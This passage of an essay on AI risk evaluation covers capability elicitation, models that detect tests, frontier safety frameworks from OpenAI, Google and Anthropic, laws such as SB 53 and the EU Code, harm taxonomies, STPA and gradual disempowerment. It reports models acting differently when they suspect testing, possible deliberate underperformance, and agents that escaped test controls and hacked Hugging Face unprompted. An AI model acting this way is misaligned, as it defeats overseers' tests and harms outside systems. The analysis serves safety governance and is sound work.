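Testers can narrow this gap by trying hard to draw out dangerous abilities. Sharkey and colleagues suggest training the model further on the dangerous task, which gives an approximate upper limit on what a clever prompt could get it to do. This is stronger evidence than a few failed prompts, but it is risky because the testers deliberately make the system more dangerous. Some company policies and laws require extra safeguards above a capability threshold, so a test that misses an ability can delay those safeguards.

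Propensities are harder to test than capabilities. A single success shows that a system can do something, but testers need a representative sample of the situations it will meet to show that it tends not to do it. They also need the system to behave in the test as it would elsewhere, and there is now good evidence that models often detect when they are being tested.

In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, including a scenario where the model could frame someone for financial crimes. According to the model's system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often wrote in all three basic scenarios that it thought it was in a test. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised the test when it didn't write this, and did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

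Anthropic reached a more hopeful conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Upstox, a financial news site, reported that the model generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, an effect Anthropic called moderate. Anthropic did not think this prevented it from learning about important problems, because it had improved its tests and also used trial deployments and tools that examine a model's internal workings. It made a similar judgement about Mythos Preview, which it considered too weak at deception to invalidate the evidence. These judgements may well be right, but they rest partly on tests of the same models.

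The findings about Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 concern how models choose to behave, and don't show that either model hid an ability. But a model that recognises a capability test could fail it on purpose, and the testers would see the same result as if it lacked the ability. Withholding an affordance avoids this problem. An agent with no payment card can't spend money whether or not it knows that someone is watching, though it can still ask the owner for a card.

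## Choosing which catastrophic harms to track

The model's developer, unlike the candle shop's owner, has reason to test whether the agent could help someone make a biological weapon, and has to decide which other dangers deserve the same effort. When making this decision, AI companies and regulators mostly give up on monitoring all influence. They name a few severe harms, work out how a model could cause each one, and choose something to measure among the steps that lead to it.

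A *threat model* is a described path from an AI system to a particular harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the path into five stages, from the first idea to the release, and the company tests whether a model gives useful help at each stage. A quantity measured on such a path is often called a *key risk indicator*. Campos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, pair each of these with an indicator of how well the safeguards work:

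$$\text{risk indicator} \ge a \ \Rightarrow\ \text{safeguard indicator} \ge b$$

For example, once a model solves 70% of a set of laboratory problems as well as a specialist would, its filters might have to stop 99.9% of attempts to misuse that skill.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then built on them. The policies differ in strictness. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of them and finds that eight include conditions for halting development.

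### How three companies make their lists

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the harm it could cause meets five criteria. The examples in the right-hand column are added here.

| Criterion | The harm must | It therefore excludes, for example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Follow from a causal path that someone can identify | Mechanisms nobody has thought of |
| Measurable | Depend on a capability that tests can track closely | A slow change in how people form opinions |
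| Severe | Kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | A cyberattack that costs $20 billion |
| Net new | Be out of reach with the tools of 2021 | Fraud that people already commit as cheaply and as widely |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Be felt at once, or be impossible to remedy | Slow damage that people could still repair |

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. The first two criteria depend on what people know, not on how bad the harm would be. That makes sense for a testing programme, which needs something to measure, but it also means a harm can be left off the list because too little is known about it. OpenAI partly compensates with a second list of areas to research, which includes nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in tests.

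OpenAI's original list included persuasion, with a threshold for content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief they would normally reject. The company removed persuasion in 2025, explaining that the problem mostly needs society-wide solutions and doesn't fit the criteria. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, finds this unconvincing because a need for wider measures doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own share of the responsibility.

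Each tracked area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that a model called Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks, the first time the company had placed a model at that level.

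By then OpenAI had already slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. It gives two reasons: early evidence about Astra and an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models had got past the controls meant to isolate them and broken into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

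So a threshold did help to change a company's behaviour, which sceptics of voluntary policies might not have expected. But the harm to Hugging Face came from models acting on their own during testing, before any release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that cyberattacks were the only tracked area in which a threshold triggered safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. OpenAI now wants an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

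Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works backwards from harm. Its staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then define a *critical capability level* as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Let $C_i$ be the set needed for path $i$, and $M$ the capabilities the model has. No foreseen path is open to the model if

$$C_i \not\subseteq M \quad \text{for every foreseen path } i.$$

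This saves effort because a model that lacks one ability a path requires cannot complete that path. But the check covers only the listed paths, so a model that passes may still have every ability it needs for an unlisted one.

Google also sets *alert thresholds* below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. For example, if test scores rise by four points a month and Google tests every three months, the alert threshold must be at least 12 points below the critical level. In April 2026 Google added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One of them applies when a model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control. Google therefore responds to the kind of uncertainty that can keep a harm off the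 list under OpenAI's first two criteria.

Unlike OpenAI, Google still has a critical level for harmful manipulation, though it describes this level as exploratory. It also commits to keep looking for other kinds of severe risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels but notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

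Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, in effect since July) gives examples of catastrophic harm, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but sets no numerical cutoff. Its thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or persuasion. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because Anthropic can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. GovAI considers this separation better, on balance, than promises the company would not keep.

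It can be hard to observe when a threshold has been crossed, as with the one for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in pace, largely because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. At double the pace, one year brings two years' progress, a factor of $9^2 = 81$.

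In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anyone who waits to measure a doubled pace will learn of it late. A forecast gives earlier warning but is much harder for outsiders to check.

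### What the law names

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to look for others. A template policy that METR (2025) wrote with the Code in mind describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

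That duty to search is the most direct legal answer to the problem of omissions. A slow loss of privacy or jobs could qualify under it, but not under OpenAI's own criteria. But the result depends on how hard a company looks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies, covers only the four named risks. It sets no risk levels for manipulation, on the grounds that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

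California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks.

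The law's severity threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, but the words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many incidents. If shop agents cost 10,000 small firms $200,000 each, the total is $2 billion, but no single case comes near the threshold.

| List | Harms it names | Examples of what it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Persuasion; slow harm that people could still repair |
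| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Changes in people's beliefs that nobody set out to cause |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Separate thresholds for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and persuasion |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others the company finds | Whatever the company's search misses |
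| SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Manipulation; harm spread over many incidents |

It's also unclear whether the EU's rules cover research. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

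The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Its duties for the most capable models also cover risks that arise from their development. It is hard to say whether a test that was supposed to stay in a simulation becomes a real-world test when the model gets out, though the answer would not have changed the intrusion Hugging Face suffered.

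### Sorting every possible harm

A list of named harms can always omit one. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to avoid this with a series of yes-or-no questions about who is responsible for a societal-scale harm:

1. Is some unified group mainly accountable for creating the AI technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did its creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, bigger than expected.
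3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is Type 3, worse than expected.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Engineers use the same logic in *fault trees*, where the branches at each point cover every possibility, so every failure must end up somewhere.

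The first question helps identify harms that company policies tend to miss. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and cut the value of US shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. A test of any one of those programs might have found nothing wrong with it, and a threshold on a single model's capabilities could miss harms from interaction in the same way.

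A set of categories can cover every case and still be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, which covers every harm without helping anyone understand them. The questions they use to sort harms are much better, but they too apply only after someone has described the harm.

One of their stories is about an assistant that suggests replies to emails and explains its suggestions. It learns from which replies people send, and people send more of the suggested replies when the explanations make them nervous about offending someone. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. This is clearly Type 3. A company that had only the six types to go on would know that its product might turn out worse than expected, but would have no reason to measure anxiety. The creators later wish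 they had asked users how they felt about their email.

Slattery and colleagues (2024) built the MIT AI Risk Repository by extracting 777 risks from 43 existing classifications, and it has since grown. They sorted the risks by cause (whether a person or an AI acted, on purpose or not, before or after release) and by subject, with 23 subdomains. The average classification mentioned 34% of the subdomains, and the fullest mentioned about 70%. An overseer who compares a new list with the repository will therefore probably find risks the list omits, with very little effort. But the repository can't contain a risk that no source described, and an overseer can't work out from its categories alone which variable would reveal the harm.

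### From a loss to a threshold

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the mechanisms that could cause harm. Engineers developed it for systems such as aircraft, where an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst starts with the losses that people want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback they get. For each control action, the analyst asks whether a hazard could arise if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. The analyst then works out how each unsafe case could come about.

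Suppose a developer wants to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face. One path through the analysis might run as follows.

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | Someone else's computer systems are compromised |
| Hazard | A model under test can reach computers outside the test network |
| Control structure | Staff can cut the network connection, and logs and alerts tell them what the model is doing |
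| Unsafe control action | Staff cut the connection too late |
| Loss scenario | Staff believe the model has no internet access, so nobody checks its traffic |
| Monitored variables | Connections to outside addresses; minutes from the first connection to the cut-off |
| Thresholds | One connection; 20 minutes |

Anthropic's evaluators held the same false belief during the company's cybersecurity tests. A test of the model's hacking skill would not have revealed the mistake, but STPA can catch mistakes like this because it treats the staff's beliefs as part of the system.

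The 20-minute threshold is based on how long an attack takes. If the fastest attack in rehearsals takes 25 minutes from the first outside connection to a break-in, staff who cut the connection within 20 minutes have five to spare. OpenAI now aims to alert its teams within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something. After a serious alert, the teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. A response that can take an hour is too slow to stop a 25-minute attack, so the developer would need a program that blocks the connection automatically.

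In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published safety argument about an AI agent working inside an AI company and identified causes that a less structured approach might miss. This was one hypothetical deployment, so it is uncertain how much STPA would add elsewhere. STPA also takes a lot of work, since a system with 15 control actions has 60 combinations of action and error to consider, each with several possible explanations. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of this work.

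People still have to name the losses in STPA. An analyst who begins with "the shop loses money" or "customers are misled" will probably not think of a competitor's surplus wax. Catastrophic harms are easier to name, because most people agree that mass death and attacks on power grids are losses, and there are far fewer such outcomes than ways they could happen.

### Are the threat models complete?

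Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that safety evaluations depend on assumptions that developers often leave unstated. Three of these are that the threat models are comprehensive, that the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous ones, and that testers have drawn out what the model can do. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, all three hold with a probability of only

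$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73.$$

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well.

Developers have partly followed the first half of this advice. In its argument about misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explicitly claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient", which outsiders can now challenge. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

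Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, but a developer can gather some evidence on completeness. Software inspectors sometimes estimate how many bugs they have missed from the overlap between two independent searches, and the same could work for threat models. Suppose one team lists 40 paths to a harm, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

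The teams have found 46 different paths, so about four are probably missing. That estimate is likely too low, because two teams with similar training will overlook the same things. Still, if both teams had found only five of the same paths, the estimated total would be 240, and the threat models would clearly be insufficient.

A better reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that some safeguards, such as cutting off internet access during tests, also block paths nobody listed. Different paths often require the same abilities, such as carrying out a long plan without help, so a test designed for one threat may warn of another. These replies are much more convincing for sudden attacks by a single system than for harm that builds up across society.

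### Losing influence without crossing a line

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that might never cross any of these thresholds. Governments, businesses and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to consider what people want, and those that keep relying on people lose out to competitors that use AI. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to defend their influence in the others, as when wealthy automated firms lobby for laws that suit them.

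No single AI has to seek power or disobey anyone for this to happen. Critch and Russell tell a similar story about a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with each other. Most people benefit at first, but conditions then worsen so slowly that nobody can organise a response before the change is irreversible.

One reply is that slow changes can have thresholds too, if people choose them well. Suppose the share of important decisions that people make themselves falls by 3% a year. An alarm set for a 5% fall in any one year never goes off, although after 20 years only

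$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$$

of the original share remains. An alarm for a total fall of 20% goes off in the eighth year. The threshold has to be on the accumulated change, and the baseline must stay fixed instead of moving forward each year.

The variable to track is harder to choose. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with measures of AI's role in culture and government. EY asked in a survey whether organisations let agents make or approve material decisions, and repeating that question every year could provide a crude indicator.

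Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. The severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the potential for such harm grew over time, and users rated these conversations more highly than others. A developer who trained a model on those ratings could make the problem worse, as OpenAI seems to have done with sycophancy. The study doesn't measure whether people are losing influence over institutions, which is Kulveit and colleagues' main concern.

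None of these indicators can show whether people have delegated control or lost it. Labour's share of income could fall because people own the machines and are happy to work less. How much a town council loses by leaving its budget to an AI system depends on whether anyone there still knows how to draw one up and could take the job back next year. It would be more useful to have the council occasionally draft a budget without the system, and record how long it takes and how good the result is.

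Even a good indicator is useful only if someone can respond to it. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer can delay the release. But if the share of decisions that people make falls below some agreed level, no single company will have caused the fall or be able to reverse it. A government could intervene, but by then it may depend on the same AI systems to collect taxes and draft laws.
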